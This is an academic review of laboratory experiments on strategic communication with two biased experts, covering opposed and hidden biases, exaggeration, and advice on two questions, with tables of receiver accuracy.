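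Unlike the senders in the example with 50 and 20, real senders do not all add exactly their bias, so a receiver could correct two reports for bias and average them to reduce the remaining error. Receivers gained nothing overall, so either these errors were small or receivers did not use the second report this way. The second sender has also heard the first report, so his own may not be an independent check.

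### Opposed experts with known biases

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, studied two senders who report at the same time and have known, opposite biases of equal size. Their experiment tested a theory of the US Congress that the economist Thomas Gilligan and the political scientist Keith Krehbiel published in the 1980s. In that theory, committee members know what a policy will do, but the legislature voting on it does not.

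The main sessions involved 320 students in Hong Kong. The state was a number from 0 to 100. One sender wanted an action 10 or 20 above the state, depending on the session, and the other wanted an action the same distance below it. Each sender saw the state and sent a number, and the receiver then chose an action, which could be any number from 0 to 100. The computer formed new groups at random in each of 30 rounds. After every round it showed all three players the state, both messages and the action, so receivers had plenty of chances to learn. In other sessions, the receiver heard only one sender.

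With these biases, full revelation is possible in theory. Krishna and Morgan constructed an equilibrium for this game in which the receiver responds to each pair of conflicting reports with an action that punishes whichever expert might have lied. Gilligan and Krehbiel had assumed, more simply, that a receiver who hears two different numbers learns nothing and chooses 50, the middle of the range.

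This simpler response deters lies only when the state is far from 50. Suppose the bias is 10 and the state is 80. The low-leaning sender wants 70. If he confirms the truth, the receiver chooses 80, which is 10 away from his target. If he contradicts it, she chooses 50, which is 20 away, so he confirms it. But if the state is 65, he wants 55. Confirming the truth would again leave him 10 away, but contradicting it would leave him only 5 away, so he contradicts it. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium, the receiver learns the truth only when the state is away from 50 by at least twice the bias. With a bias of 20, that means below 10 or above 90.

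The table shows the receiver's average squared error, so lower numbers are better. A receiver who ignored all advice and always chose 50 would score about 833.

| | Bias of 10 | Bias of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One sender: most informative equilibrium | 308 | 608 |
| One sender: observed | 134 | 383 |
| Two senders: Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium | 53 | 427 |
| Two senders: Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
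| Two senders: observed | 94 | 307 |

Receivers with two senders learned a good deal, but far from everything. When the state was 10 points higher, their action was about 8.5 points higher with a bias of 10 and 6 points higher with a bias of 20. Under full revelation, it would be 10 points higher in both cases. The larger bias made decisions worse, which Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted and Krishna and Morgan's equilibrium rules out. Gilligan and Krehbiel's exact figures fit less well, since receivers did worse than those figures at a bias of 10 and better at a bias of 20.

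Both theories predict that two opposed senders are better than one. Errors were about 30% lower with two senders at the smaller bias and 20% lower at the larger, but neither difference was statistically significant. Battaglini and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the prediction. However, the test was weak because each treatment had only four independent groups. At the larger bias, three of the four two-sender groups had lower errors than every one-sender group. A modest benefit is therefore quite possible, but the large benefit predicted in theory did not appear.

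Part of the reason is that receivers with one sender did so well. At a bias of 10, their average squared error was less than half that of the best equilibrium, which left much less for a second sender to improve.

The other part is that each of the two Hong Kong senders exaggerated in his own direction, so the truth lay between their messages in more than 95% of cases. If they had named the action they wanted, their messages would usually have been 20 points apart at the smaller bias and 40 at the larger, but the actual gaps averaged 48 and 75. Vespa and Wilson also found exaggeration when experts advised on two questions.

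Such wide gaps make sense if senders expect the receiver to average the two messages, and her choices did tend to follow the average. Suppose the state is 50 and the biases are 10, so the high-leaning sender wants her to choose 60 and the low-leaning sender wants 40. If the high-leaning sender expects his opponent to say 40, he must say 80 to bring the average to 60. An opponent who foresees this must say 0 to bring the average down to 40. The high-leaning sender would then need to say 120, but the scale stops at 100.

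Many senders chose messages at the ends of the scale. With a bias of 20, high-leaning senders said "100" for states as low as the twenties, and low-leaning senders said "0" for states almost as high as 70. A receiver who hears 0 and 100 cannot recover the truth by subtracting a known bias, because the same pair of messages fits a wide range of states.

Battaglini and colleagues also describe a "confusion effect", in which receivers who hear conflicting messages ignore both and choose 50. At the larger bias, 10.7% of actions were within half a point of 50, although the state was that close to 50 in only 0.5% of rounds. Choices near 50 were rarer with one sender, but the difference was statistically clear only at the larger bias.

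Confusion may not explain all of these choices. A receiver who hears 0 and 100 has little else to go on, and may deliberately choose 50 because it is the midpoint. Even at the larger bias, only about one choice in nine was near 50, so the senders' extreme messages may have done at least as much damage as receivers who gave up on them.

### A choice between a proposal and the status quo

The legislature in these sessions could choose any policy, which political scientists call an open rule. Under a closed rule, it can only accept a committee member's bill or keep the existing policy. In the closed-rule sessions, the high-leaning sender proposed a number, and the receiver had to choose between that number and a status quo of 50. The low-leaning sender could still send a message, but only as advice.

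Gilligan and Krehbiel predicted that this restriction would make the receiver's errors vary less, because more of what the senders know reaches the decision, but would also tilt decisions towards what the proposer wants. The average squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average, so the first effect lowers it and the second raises it. Krishna and Morgan's equilibria imply instead that the open rule gives smaller errors and that neither rule tilts decisions.

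Proposers used their power to propose their own ideal action, to within half a point, in 70% of rounds at the smaller bias and 53% at the larger. They proposed the receiver's ideal action in only about 3% of rounds.

Receivers judged these proposals fairly sensibly. Suppose the bias is 10 and the receiver expects proposers to ask for what they want. A proposal of 40 then suggests a state of 30, so she should accept it because 40 is closer to 30 than the status quo of 50 is. A proposal of 62 suggests a state of 52, so she does better by keeping 50. In the experiment, receivers accepted almost every proposal below 50 and rejected more than half of those between 50 and 50 plus twice the bias. They did not need the second sender's advice to make either choice.

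As a result, the final action was the proposer's ideal in 60.5% of rounds at the smaller bias and 37% at the larger. On average, decisions were six or seven points from the state, compared with one to three under the open rule. This supports Gilligan and Krehbiel's prediction of a tilt. Their other prediction did not hold, since the variance of the errors was about the same under both rules.

Overall, receivers' average squared error at the smaller bias was 131 under the closed rule, which limited their choices, and 94 when they could choose freely. At the larger bias, the figures were 368 and 307. The first difference is borderline significant (p = 0.057) and the second is not significant (p = 0.17). Limiting receivers' choices therefore had no visible benefit and probably increased their error at the smaller bias.

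Changing what the second sender could say made more difference. Battaglini and colleagues recruited another 233 students for sessions that varied the design. In one variation, the second sender under the closed rule could report a range, such as "between 40 and 60", instead of a single number. With a bias of 10, the average squared error fell to 75, significantly below the 134 that receivers had with one sender. With a bias of 20, it was 351, which was not significantly better than with one sender. In another variation, the same three people stayed together for the whole session, which should have made it easier to settle on an equilibrium. The main patterns remained, so constant changes of partner are unlikely to explain the lack of full revelation.

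### When the biases are hidden

A receiver who does not know the senders' biases cannot subtract them from the advice. Suppose the state is 50 and a sender with an upward bias tells her 70. She knows only that his bias is between 0 and 50, so even if she assumes he added exactly his bias, the state could be anything from 20 to 70.

A second sender can help. Suppose he leans downwards, also by an unknown amount between 0 and 50, and reports 40. If he has subtracted his bias, the state lies between 40 and 90. The two reports together place it between 40 and 70. If all biases in the range are equally likely, her best guess is the midpoint, 55. Averaging is sensible, but it leaves an error of 5 because one sender added 20 and the other subtracted only 10, and she cannot tell which of them exaggerated more.

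The receiver's error grows as the senders exaggerate more. If each sender shifts his report by twice his bias, she hears 90 and 30. Even if she knows they are doubling, the state could lie anywhere from 30 to 90. If she guesses the midpoint, 60, her error doubles to 10.

Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, studied a game of this kind. The state was a whole number from −100 to 100, and the two senders simultaneously reported any whole number from −150 to 150. Each sender knew his own bias but not the other's, and the receiver knew neither. In one possible equilibrium of such games, called jamming, a sender directly counters what his opponent says so that the receiver cannot learn the truth. Minozzi and Woon compared behaviour with this prediction, with babbling, and with the vague messages of the one-sender game.

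None of these equilibria closely matched how participants played. Senders conveyed more information than theory predicts, because their messages, though exaggerated, still varied with the state, and receivers did well by averaging them. But senders exaggerated more over the 24 or 32 rounds, and communication broke down.

An earlier companion paper, *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012), gives more detail about how this happened. It reports six sessions in Pittsburgh with 66 people as senders. One sender's bias was drawn at random from 0 to 50 and the other's from −50 to 0. The computer drew new biases and formed new groups each round. A receiver earned 100 points minus the distance between her action and the state, and a sender earned 100 minus the distance between her action and his own target. After each round, players saw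 their group's messages, the receiver's action and everyone's target.

A sender who expects the receiver to average has strong reasons to exaggerate. Let T be the state, S the amount by which he wants the action to exceed it, and e the amount by which he expects his opponent to understate it. His message m brings the average to his target when

½(m + T − e) = T + S, which gives m = T + 2S + e.

The sender should add twice his bias, plus whatever he expects the other sender to subtract. If the other sender reasons the same way, both keep exaggerating more, and only the limits of the scale or a dislike of telling large lies stops them.

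Most senders moved in this direction. Only 17 of the 66 ever sent a message that departed from the truth in the direction opposite to their bias, and only 10 sent their least exaggerated message after their most exaggerated one. The size of the exaggerations varied widely. Among senders who played 32 rounds, one never exaggerated by more than 38 points, while another exaggerated by as much as 176.

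Much of the growth in exaggeration had little to do with the senders' current biases or with what they had seen opponents do. Senders exaggerated by very different amounts, so their exaggerations did not cancel out in the average as equal ones would have. Receivers kept choosing close to the average message and became worse off over time.

Minozzi and Woon also wanted to know whether competition weakens people's reluctance to lie. In two of the six sessions, they called the senders "lobbyists" and the receiver "the legislator", and gave everyone a short written warning that legislators do not always know whether lobbyists have an interest in telling the truth. The payoffs were the same as in the other four sessions, which used neutral labels. Since many people expect lobbyists to lie, the label might make lying feel more acceptable.

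At first, the "lobbyists" slanted their reports more toward their biases than other senders did. By the last round, the difference had disappeared and both groups were exaggerating heavily. Minozzi and Woon conclude that competition had crowded out the aversion to lying that had initially restrained some senders.

The evidence for that conclusion is fragile. The initial difference between the groups was not significant in the simplest analysis (p = 0.18) and became significant (p = 0.033) only after Minozzi and Woon allowed for changes over time and for how much each sender's past opponents had exaggerated. The theory also predicted that the labels would increase exaggeration in general, as well as strengthen the response to bias, but there was no general increase. It seems unlikely that the labels merely helped people understand the game, because the "lobbyists" did slightly worse on a quiz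 about the rules.

Senders may also exaggerate less than predicted for reasons other than honesty. In Minozzi and Woon's 2016 analysis, both level-k thinking and a model in which players learn from experience predicted far more exaggeration than senders used. They describe senders who know they must exaggerate but do too little of it, and who respond too weakly to their own biases and their opponents' past behaviour. That could reflect limited reasoning as easily as a dislike of lying, and Lafky and colleagues found little sign of honesty for its own sake in a one-sender game. The evidence that exaggeration grows is much stronger than the evidence about what causes it.

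### Two experts with the same interest in misleading

Experts with opposed interests at least push the receiver in different directions. In *Cheap Talk Games with Two-Senders and Different Modes of Communication*, Bayindir and colleagues (2020) instead gave both senders the same interest, which conflicted directly with the receiver's. A patient faces something like this when two surgeons would both profit from operating on her.

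The 92 subjects were students at a university in Ankara. They played in fixed groups of four and rotated through the roles of receiver, two senders, and an observer who guessed how the round would turn out. In each round, the computer picked payoff table A or B with equal probability. Both senders knew which table it was, and each named A or B to the receiver, who then chose between two actions without knowing the table. The right action earned her 9 Turkish lira and each sender 0.50. The wrong one earned her 1 and each sender 4.50.

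Every group played 12 rounds in which the senders sent their messages simultaneously and 12 in which the second sender saw the first one's message before choosing his own. In the final 12 rounds, the receiver chose between the two formats.

In equilibrium the messages carry no information, and each is true half the time. Senders in the experiment told the truth in about 53% of cases, not significantly different from 50% (p = 0.057). Bayindir and colleagues conclude that the overcommunication found with one sender becomes insignificant when there are two. But a p-value this close to the usual 0.05 threshold does not show that overcommunication disappeared. Their experiment also had no one-sender treatment, so the comparison depends on earlier studies with other subjects.

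The receiver could learn slightly more from agreement between the senders than from a single message. When the senders sent their messages simultaneously, 54% of all messages were true, compared with 58.2% of messages that agreed. This is about what we would expect if each sender decided independently whether to lie. Both would tell the truth in 29% of rounds (0.54 × 0.54) and both would lie in 21% (0.46 × 0.46), so they would agree in about half of all rounds and be truthful in about 58% of those.

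Even so, the second message would not help her choose correctly more often. Suppose she follows the senders when they agree and guesses when they disagree. They agree and are right in 29% of rounds, and she guesses right in half of the 50% in which they disagree, so she is right 54% of the time. She would do equally well by listening to one sender and ignoring the other. With a second opinion she knows when to be more confident, but that is of no use when she has only two actions and no safe alternative.

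Receivers followed agreeing messages 56.5% of the time when the senders spoke at the same time and 59.6% when they spoke in turn. Only the second figure is significantly above 50%. Bayindir and colleagues take these results as evidence that the excessive trust in one-sender games persists with two senders. Receivers did trust more than the senders' incentives justified, but less than the senders' actual behavior justified. Agreeing messages were true slightly more often than not, so a receiver who knew this would have followed them every time.

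Speaking order made only a small difference. When senders spoke in turn, the first told the truth exactly half the time. The second told the truth 54% of the time after a true message and 58.9% of the time after a false one. Because second senders tended to contradict lies, the two messages agreed less often than when senders spoke simultaneously (46.4% against 51.4%), and agreement was a slightly weaker sign of truth (54.5% against 58.2%).

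Bayindir and colleagues suggest that a receiver who simply follows the experts' advice when they agree should ask both at once. If the experts speak in turn, she should follow the second. These recommendations rest on differences of only a few percentage points, and the experts' incentives don't explain why the second would be more honest.

When receivers could choose the format, they picked simultaneous messages slightly more often than messages in turn, but the difference was not significant. Their choices depended more on the last round than on their average earnings under each format. They were more likely to choose a format if they had just won with it.

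### How known and opposed biases change the result

In both experiments with known biases, a second opinion added less than theory predicts, but the receivers behaved in almost opposite ways. Minozzi and Woon's receivers corrected for exaggeration well enough to make the second message redundant, while Battaglini and colleagues' receivers sometimes seemed to stop using the messages. Both results are possible because receivers can correct for exaggeration only if it is predictable and the messages stay within the scale. If a sender always adds 20, the receiver can infer from a report of 70 that the state is 50. But a report of 100 reveals very little if the sender says "100" whenever the state is above 25, even if the receiver knows his bias exactly.

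When the senders have opposing biases, some of their exaggerations cancel out, but each sender also has a reason to exaggerate more to offset the other. This extra exaggeration was strong in Hong Kong, where senders with a bias of 20 often reported values at the ends of the scale. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, the receiver's results were no different whether the senders were opposed or aligned.

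Speaking order might explain part of this contrast, since the 2019 senders spoke in turn and the Hong Kong senders spoke at the same time. A sender who hears his opponent first does not have to guess how extreme the opponent's claim will be. Bayindir and colleagues found little effect of order, but their senders had no reason to offset each other, so their result does not settle whether order matters for opposed experts.

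When biases are hidden, a second sender with an opposing bias is in principle more valuable, because the receiver cannot correct either report on its own. Receivers who averaged the reports in the two Pittsburgh studies benefited from having both, at least in the early rounds. How much they gained over having a single sender is unclear, since the 2012 sessions always had two. The benefit also depends on the senders leaning in opposite directions by similar amounts. If the state is 50 and both senders lean upwards, with hidden biases of 10 and 20, they might report 60 and 70. The average is 65, which is further from the truth than the lower report alone.

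Agreement is therefore stronger evidence in some games than in others. When two opposed senders give the same number, each has passed up a chance to push the decision their own way, so their agreement is good evidence. Two senders who both gain from the same mistake have no such reason to disagree. In the Ankara experiment, such senders' agreement was informative only because some of them told the truth more than their interests required.

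A survey by Blume, Lai and Lim similarly finds some evidence that extra experts help but little support for full revelation. None of the experiments described here tested two experts with hidden biases that lean the same way.

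## Laboratory results when experts advise on two questions at once

According to Battaglini's theory, a receiver with two questions can learn the whole truth from two biased experts if she relies on each expert only where his interests match hers.

Two laboratory experiments tested whether people can learn the truth from two biased experts who advise on two questions at once. People did well when each expert was unbiased on one of the questions, because they could believe him on that question. They did much worse when both experts were biased on both questions and they could find the truth only by comparing the experts' answers.

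### Two questions on two circles

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, recruited 249 students at New York University. The two questions were circles marked in degrees, and the right answer to each was a whole number from 1 to 360. The computer drew one answer for each circle, so there were 129,600 equally likely states. Two senders, X and Y, saw the state and each recommended a point on both circles. The receiver saw their recommendations and then chose a point on each circle.

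Vespa and Wilson wanted to make full revelation as likely as possible, so they used circles. On a circle, 370 degrees is the same as 10 degrees, which means no pair of recommendations can point to an impossible state.

A player earned $20 in a round if the receiver chose exactly what that player wanted. Earnings fell by $8 for every 45 degrees of distance between the receiver's choice and what the player wanted, to a minimum of $5. The distance combined the differences on both circles, so 30 degrees on one and 40 on the other counted as 50, the square root of 30² + 40². Everyone knew both senders' biases, and the receiver's screen displayed them.

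The treatments differed only in the direction of the biases, shown here in degrees.

| Treatment | X's bias on questions 1 and 2 | Y's bias on questions 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 0 and +60 | +60 and 0 |
| Partly rotated | −30 and +50 | +50 and +30 |
| Fully rotated | −45 and +45 | +45 and +45 |

We can draw each bias as an arrow, with question 1 running across the page and question 2 running up it. In the unrotated treatment, X's arrow points straight up and Y's points straight to the right. The other two treatments turn both arrows by the same angle. The arrows stay about 60 degrees long and at right angles to each other, so in theory the receiver can learn everything in all three treatments.

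In the unrotated treatment, X has no bias on question 1 and Y has none on question 2, so the receiver should follow X's advice on the first and Y's on the second. In the other treatments, both senders are biased on both questions.

Each student spent five rounds in each of the three roles and saw the state, the recommendations and the receiver's choice after every round. In the last five rounds, every student was a receiver and responded to recommendations that senders in other groups had made earlier.

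### Accuracy fell as the biases turned

Vespa and Wilson measured how much receivers learned with an efficiency score:

efficiency = (babbling distance − observed distance) ÷ (babbling distance − full-revelation distance).

The babbling distance is a receiver's average distance from the state if the messages carried no information, which is about 138 degrees on these circles. The full-revelation distance is zero. A score of 0% therefore means the receiver learned nothing, and 100% means she always found the exact state.

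Receivers scored 77% on average in the unrotated treatment, 57% in the partly rotated one and 40% in the fully rotated one, which correspond to average errors of about 32, 59 and 82 degrees. In the last five rounds of the unrotated treatment, receivers picked the exact state out of 129,600 in 58 of 240 cases. Vespa and Wilson counted only one such success among 665 choices in the two rotated treatments.

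The advice still helped receivers after the full rotation. They earned $9.28 a round on average, compared with the $5.86 they could expect from uninformative messages, and two-thirds of them were significantly closer to the state than chance would explain. But they would have earned $20 if the experts had fully revealed the state.

### The inference that receivers missed

For example, suppose the right answers in the fully rotated treatment are 100 on question 1 and 200 on question 2. X wants 55 and 245, and Y wants 145 and 245. Both exaggerate in the directions they prefer, X by 40 on each question and Y by 20. X therefore recommends 60 and 240, and Y recommends 120 and 220.

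| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X's recommendation | 60 | 240 |
| Y's recommendation | 120 | 220 |
| Average | 90 | 230 |
| Correction from the other question | +10 | −30 |
| Corrected answer | 100 | 200 |

Averaging gives the receiver 90 and 230, and both numbers are wrong. On question 1, the senders bias their reports in opposite directions, so the truth lies between 60 and 120, but she can't tell where. On question 2, both senders bias their reports upwards, so she knows that 220 is too high, but not by how much.

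The recommendations on each question can be used to correct the average recommendation on the other. Both senders exaggerate upwards on question 2, so the difference between their recommendations there shows that X exaggerated by 20 more than Y. The truth on question 1 must therefore be nearer to Y's number than to X's, and moving half of that 20 from the average towards Y's number gives 100. The senders exaggerate in opposite directions on question 1, so the gap of 60 between their recommendations there is the sum of their exaggerations. Their average exaggeration is therefore 30, and subtracting it from the average recommendation on question 2 gives 200.

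Both corrections follow the same rule. The receiver takes the average on one question and subtracts half of Y's recommendation minus X's on the other:

answer 1 = 90 − ½ (220 − 240) = 100

answer 2 = 230 − ½ (120 − 60) = 200.

She does not need to know how much either sender exaggerates. The rule works as long as each sender shifts his two answers in proportion to his two biases, which in this treatment means shifting both answers by the same amount.

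Nor can a sender profit from her use of the rule. If X raises either of his recommendations by 2 degrees, both of her answers rise by 1. He would like a higher answer on question 2 but a lower one on question 1. If he moves both answers by c, the square of his distance from what he wants becomes

(c + 45)² + (c − 45)² = 2c² + 4,050,

which is smallest when c is zero. Y can only push the two answers in opposite directions, although he wants both to rise, so he is stuck in the same way.

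When answering one question, receivers in the experiment made almost no use of the senders' recommendations on the other. Vespa and Wilson estimated the weight receivers gave to the difference between those recommendations. In the fully rotated treatment, the correct weight is −0.5, but the estimates were 0.02 for question 1 and −0.05 for question 2. In the partly rotated treatment, the correct weight is −0.44, but the estimates were −0.11 and 0.02. None of the four estimates differs significantly from zero.

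Within each question, receivers reasoned fairly well. When the senders were biased in opposite directions, most receivers averaged the recommendations and gave more weight to the less biased sender. With biases of −30 and +50, for example, many gave the less biased sender about 60% of the weight. A minority weighted both senders equally even when one was clearly more biased.

When both senders were biased in the same direction, 51% of receivers in the partly rotated treatment and 62% in the fully rotated one took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount, often close to the smaller bias. Most of the others averaged the two recommendations. In the example above, a receiver using the most common strategies would choose the average, 90, on question 1 and 220 − 45 = 175 on question 2.

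Those two choices contradict each other. When she chooses 90, she assumes that X and Y exaggerated equally, but their answers to question 2 show that they did not. Vespa and Wilson compare her to a receiver who believes that a different pair of senders is advising her on each question.

### How much of the loss came from receivers

The senders also contributed to the drop in accuracy. Their recommendations were centred close to what they wanted, and in every treatment they most often exaggerated in the direction of their own bias. But many did not shift their two answers in the right proportion. Allowing for deviations of up to 10 degrees, 82% of recommendations fitted the pattern in the unrotated treatment, 59% in the partly rotated one and 49% in the fully rotated one. The correct rule cannot fully undo exaggerations that depart from this pattern.

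In a longer author version of the paper, Vespa and Wilson calculated the efficiency a receiver would have achieved by applying the correct rule to the senders' actual recommendations. The gap between that efficiency and 100% is the loss due to the senders, and the rest of the loss is due to the receivers.

| Treatment | Efficiency with the correct rule | Observed efficiency | Points lost to senders | Points lost to receivers |
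|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated | 88.4% | 76.7% | 11.6 | 11.7 |
| Partly rotated | 81.4% | 57.3% | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| Fully rotated | 71.5% | 40.4% | 28.5 | 31.1 |

Senders account for slightly less than half of the loss in every treatment. A far more complicated rule, fitted to every quirk in their behaviour, would have recovered 8 to 10 of the points lost because of them, but no student could have been expected to find it.

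Neglect of the other question seems to explain only part of the receivers' share of the loss, although Vespa and Wilson attribute most of it to that neglect. They calculated that the best rule that treats the questions separately would have scored 75% in the partly rotated treatment and 59% in the fully rotated one. Neglect therefore accounts for about 6 points in the first treatment and 12 in the second. Receivers lost about 18 more points in each because they applied one-question rules inconsistently or followed no clear rule.

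One of the receivers' mistakes could happen only on a circle. Two points on a circle have two midpoints, one on each side, and the receiver has to work out which side the true answer is on. In the fully rotated treatment, receivers chose the wrong side on question 1 in 28% of cases, which put them very far from the true answer. In the unrotated treatment, a receiver who follows the unbiased sender never faces this problem. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much harder the rotated problem would be than the unrotated one on an ordinary scale.

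Treating the questions separately has another drawback that these calculations leave out. A receiver who averages gives each sender a reason to exaggerate more, as the Hong Kong experiment with a single question showed. In the fully rotated treatment, the senders had a bias of 45 degrees on both questions. They shifted their answers by 61 or 62 degrees on average on the question where their biases were in opposite directions, and by 52 or 53 where their biases were in the same direction. The gap might have widened over a longer period.

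### More practice and a different display

Five rounds of practice as a receiver may be too few to discover the correct rule, so Vespa and Wilson ran two more sessions of the fully rotated treatment with 24 new students, who played 15 final rounds as receivers instead of 5. All 24 responded to the same sequence of recommendations, taken from earlier sessions.

The students' median efficiency rose from 45% in the first five of these rounds to 62% in the last five, but this is weak evidence of learning because the later rounds happened to be easier. A fixed rule that averaged the recommendations on question 1 and subtracted 45 from the lower recommendation on question 2 would have scored 49% and then 77% in the same two sets of rounds. Fourteen of the students behaved roughly like this rule. Their median score was slightly higher than the rule's in the first five rounds and about six points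 lower in the last five.

Vespa and Wilson also tested whether any of the 14 had started to adjust their answers in the direction the other question implied. Two did so on question 1 and four on question 2, but nobody did so on both. A few people may have begun to see the connection, but any learning is slow.

The display might also have encouraged people to treat the questions as unrelated, because it showed two separate circles and required a separate click for each. In a further version, each recommendation appeared as a single point on a square map, and the receiver answered both questions with one click. With this display, 30 new students played the unrotated game and another 30 played the fully rotated game.

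The results barely changed. About half of the receivers in the unrotated game followed the correct rule. Receivers in the fully rotated game again treated the horizontal and vertical positions as separate problems. The map even reduced accuracy somewhat in the unrotated game, apparently because senders made noisier recommendations.

### A game with only four states

Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, used the smallest possible version of the problem. The answer to one question was left or right and the answer to the other was up or down, so there were four states. The receiver chose one of four matching actions, and a random guess would be right 25% of the time. Each of the 492 students, from National Taiwan University, played one of eight games for 50 rounds, always in the same role but in groups that changed at random.

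In the main game, when the state was left and up, the receiver earned 50 points for the correct action. Each sender earned only 20 points from that action and would have preferred a different one.

| Receiver's action | Sender 1 | Sender 2 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, up (correct) | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Right, up | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Left, down | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Right, down | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose the receiver follows Sender 1 on left or right and Sender 2 on up or down. If Sender 2 truthfully says "up", Sender 1 gets 20 by truthfully saying "left" and nothing by saying "right". If Sender 1 truthfully says "left", Sender 2 gets 20 by saying "up" and nothing by saying "down". Each sender therefore does best by telling the truth if the other does, which is also why the two budget analysts were honest.

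In some states of the main game, whether a sender should tell the truth depends on what he expects the other sender to do. When the state is left and down, Sender 1 gets 20 points from left and 0 from right if the receiver chooses down, but 15 from left and 60 from right if she chooses up. He should therefore tell the truth only if he thinks Sender 2 will do so with a probability of at least 9/13, or about 69%.

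Lai and colleagues designed another version without this complication, in which each sender agrees with the receiver about his own question whatever the other sender says. Vespa and Wilson's unrotated treatment has the same property. Both of Lai and colleagues' versions also had a control game with Sender 1 alone.

The table shows how often receivers chose the correct action in each game.

| Game | Rounds 1–20 | Rounds 21–50 | Rounds 41–50 |
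|---|---|---|---|
| One sender, main payoffs | 39% | 39% | 38% |
| One sender, agreement never depends on the other question | 42% | 45% | 47% |
| Two senders, main payoffs | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Two senders, agreement never depends on the other sender | 62% | 73% | 77% |
| Two senders, relabelled payoffs | 45% | 46% | 46% |
| Main payoffs, one question per sender | 68% | 84% | 91% |
| Relabelled payoffs, one question per sender | 65% | 84% | 89% |
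| Main payoffs, one question per sender, one state removed | 60% | 67% | 71% |

A second sender helped in both versions. Lai and colleagues ran four sessions of each game, and over the last 30 rounds every two-sender session did better than every session of its one-sender control. But the gain was only 9 percentage points with the main payoffs, compared with 28 when each sender's agreement with the receiver was unconditional.

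The one-sender results also differ from those of most earlier experiments, in which senders overcommunicated, meaning they revealed more than equilibrium predicts. In the most informative equilibrium of either control game, the receiver would be right half the time, and real receivers were right slightly less often. Lai and colleagues suggest that senders overcommunicate less when they can be truthful about part of the state, because they can then serve their own interests without lying outright.

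### Why two senders helped so little in the main game

In the first five games in the table, each sender could recommend an answer to both questions. In theory this should do no harm, because the receiver can ignore the half of each message that she has no reason to trust. But in the main game, receivers often failed to ignore that half.

When the state was left and down, Sender 1 wanted the receiver to choose right and up, which paid him 60. He recommended right and up in 47% of cases and told the truth on both questions in 26%. If he recommended right and up while Sender 2 truthfully recommended left and down, a receiver who listened to each sender only on his own question would take "right" from Sender 1 and "down" from Sender 2, and Sender 1 would earn nothing.

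Receivers responded this way only 52% of the time. In 33% of cases they chose right and up, as the liar had hoped. Sender 1's lie earned him an average of 21.2 points across all the messages Sender 2 might send, and the truth earned him 21.3, so he had practically no reason to be honest.

In the version with unconditional agreement, receivers who heard the same two messages chose right and down 80% of the time, so they could evidently ignore half of each message. In the main game, they lacked a clear idea of when to trust a sender on his own question, and the senders' lies made that harder to learn.

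### Limiting each sender to one question

Lai and colleagues then let Sender 1 say only "left" or "right" and Sender 2 only "up" or "down". The payoffs stayed the same, but receivers chose correctly 84% of the time over the last 30 rounds, up from 48%. In the last ten rounds, they did so 91% of the time.

The restriction had its largest effect on senders who had previously been tempted to lie. In the states where a sender's agreement with the receiver depended on the other sender, 79% to 89% of messages were truthful with the restriction. Without it, only 33% to 43% had matched what full revelation requires. Sender 1 could no longer recommend both right and up. He could still say "right", but Sender 2 would probably say "down", and receivers followed such pairs of messages at least 91% of the time, so a lie would usually earn him nothing.

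The relabelled game makes this result more useful for the harder problem on the circles. Lai and colleagues rearranged the payoffs so that Sender 1's interests matched the receiver's on a combination of the two questions instead of on left versus right. The combination was whether the state was in the pair "left and up, or right and down" or the pair "right and up, or left and down". When both senders could recommend any action, receivers were right 46% of the time and did not improve in the last ten rounds, while those in the main game reached 58%.

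In the restricted version of this game, Sender 1 could say only which pair contained the state, and Sender 2 could say only "up" or "down". Receivers again chose correctly 84% of the time. When Sender 1 named the first pair and Sender 2 said "down", receivers easily worked out that the answer was right and down. People can combine answers to an unfamiliar question with answers to a familiar one, at least when there are only four possibilities. They struggle more when the senders choose what to say and the receivers have to work out for themselves which parts to combine.

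### When the reports point to an impossible state

The restriction worked less well when some pairs of messages described a state that could not occur. Ambrus and Takahashi had raised this theoretical objection to Battaglini's result, and Lai and colleagues tested it by removing the state "right and down" from the restricted main game. The senders could still say "right" and "down", but if they did, the receiver knew that at least one of them was lying.

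Suppose the state is left and down, and Sender 1 says "right" while Sender 2 truthfully says "down". In the game with four states, the receiver believes both senders and chooses right and down, and Sender 1 earns nothing. In the game with three states, right and down is not a possible state, so the receiver has to guess whether Sender 1 lied and the state is left and down, or Sender 2 lied and the state is right and up.

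Receivers who heard this pair of messages chose right and up 43% of the time, left and down 34%, and left and up 21%. Given those responses, lying earned Sender 1 about 36 points on average if Sender 2 was honest, while telling the truth would have earned him 20. To deter such lies, receivers would have had to choose left and up at least 80% of the time, although that choice is correct only if both senders have lied. When the experimenters asked receivers at the end what state this pair of messages implied, none named left and up.

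Senders took advantage by telling the truth less often. Sender 1 told the truth in the state "left and down" 89% of the time with four states and 40% with three. Sender 2's rate in the state "right and up" fell from 79% to 41%, but unevenly: with three states, it was 20% to 30% in three sessions and 90% in the fourth.

When one state was removed, receivers' success rate fell from 84% to 67%, even though a random guess was more likely to be right. Lai and colleagues also counted only the rounds in which both senders told the truth and the receiver chose correctly, and that stricter rate fell from 84% to 50%. Limiting each expert to one question is therefore most reliable when every pair of permitted answers could be true.

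### Assigning experts to questions

Based on their results, Lai and colleagues suggest that institutions could learn more from experts by limiting which issues each one may speak about. Vespa and Wilson's results lead them to suggest that whoever sets the terms of a consultation should reframe the questions so that each expert is unbiased on one of them, for example by requiring experts to report particular measures.

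The earlier circles example shows how reframing can remove the difficult inference. The right answers were 100 and 200. X wanted the first to be 45 lower and the second 45 higher, so his preferred answers added up to 300, the true total. Y wanted both to be 45 higher, so his preferred answers were 100 apart, the true gap. The receiver could therefore ask X only for the total and Y only for the gap, then calculate the answer to question 1 as (300 − 100) / 2 = 100 and the answer to question 2 as (300 + 100) / 2 = 200.

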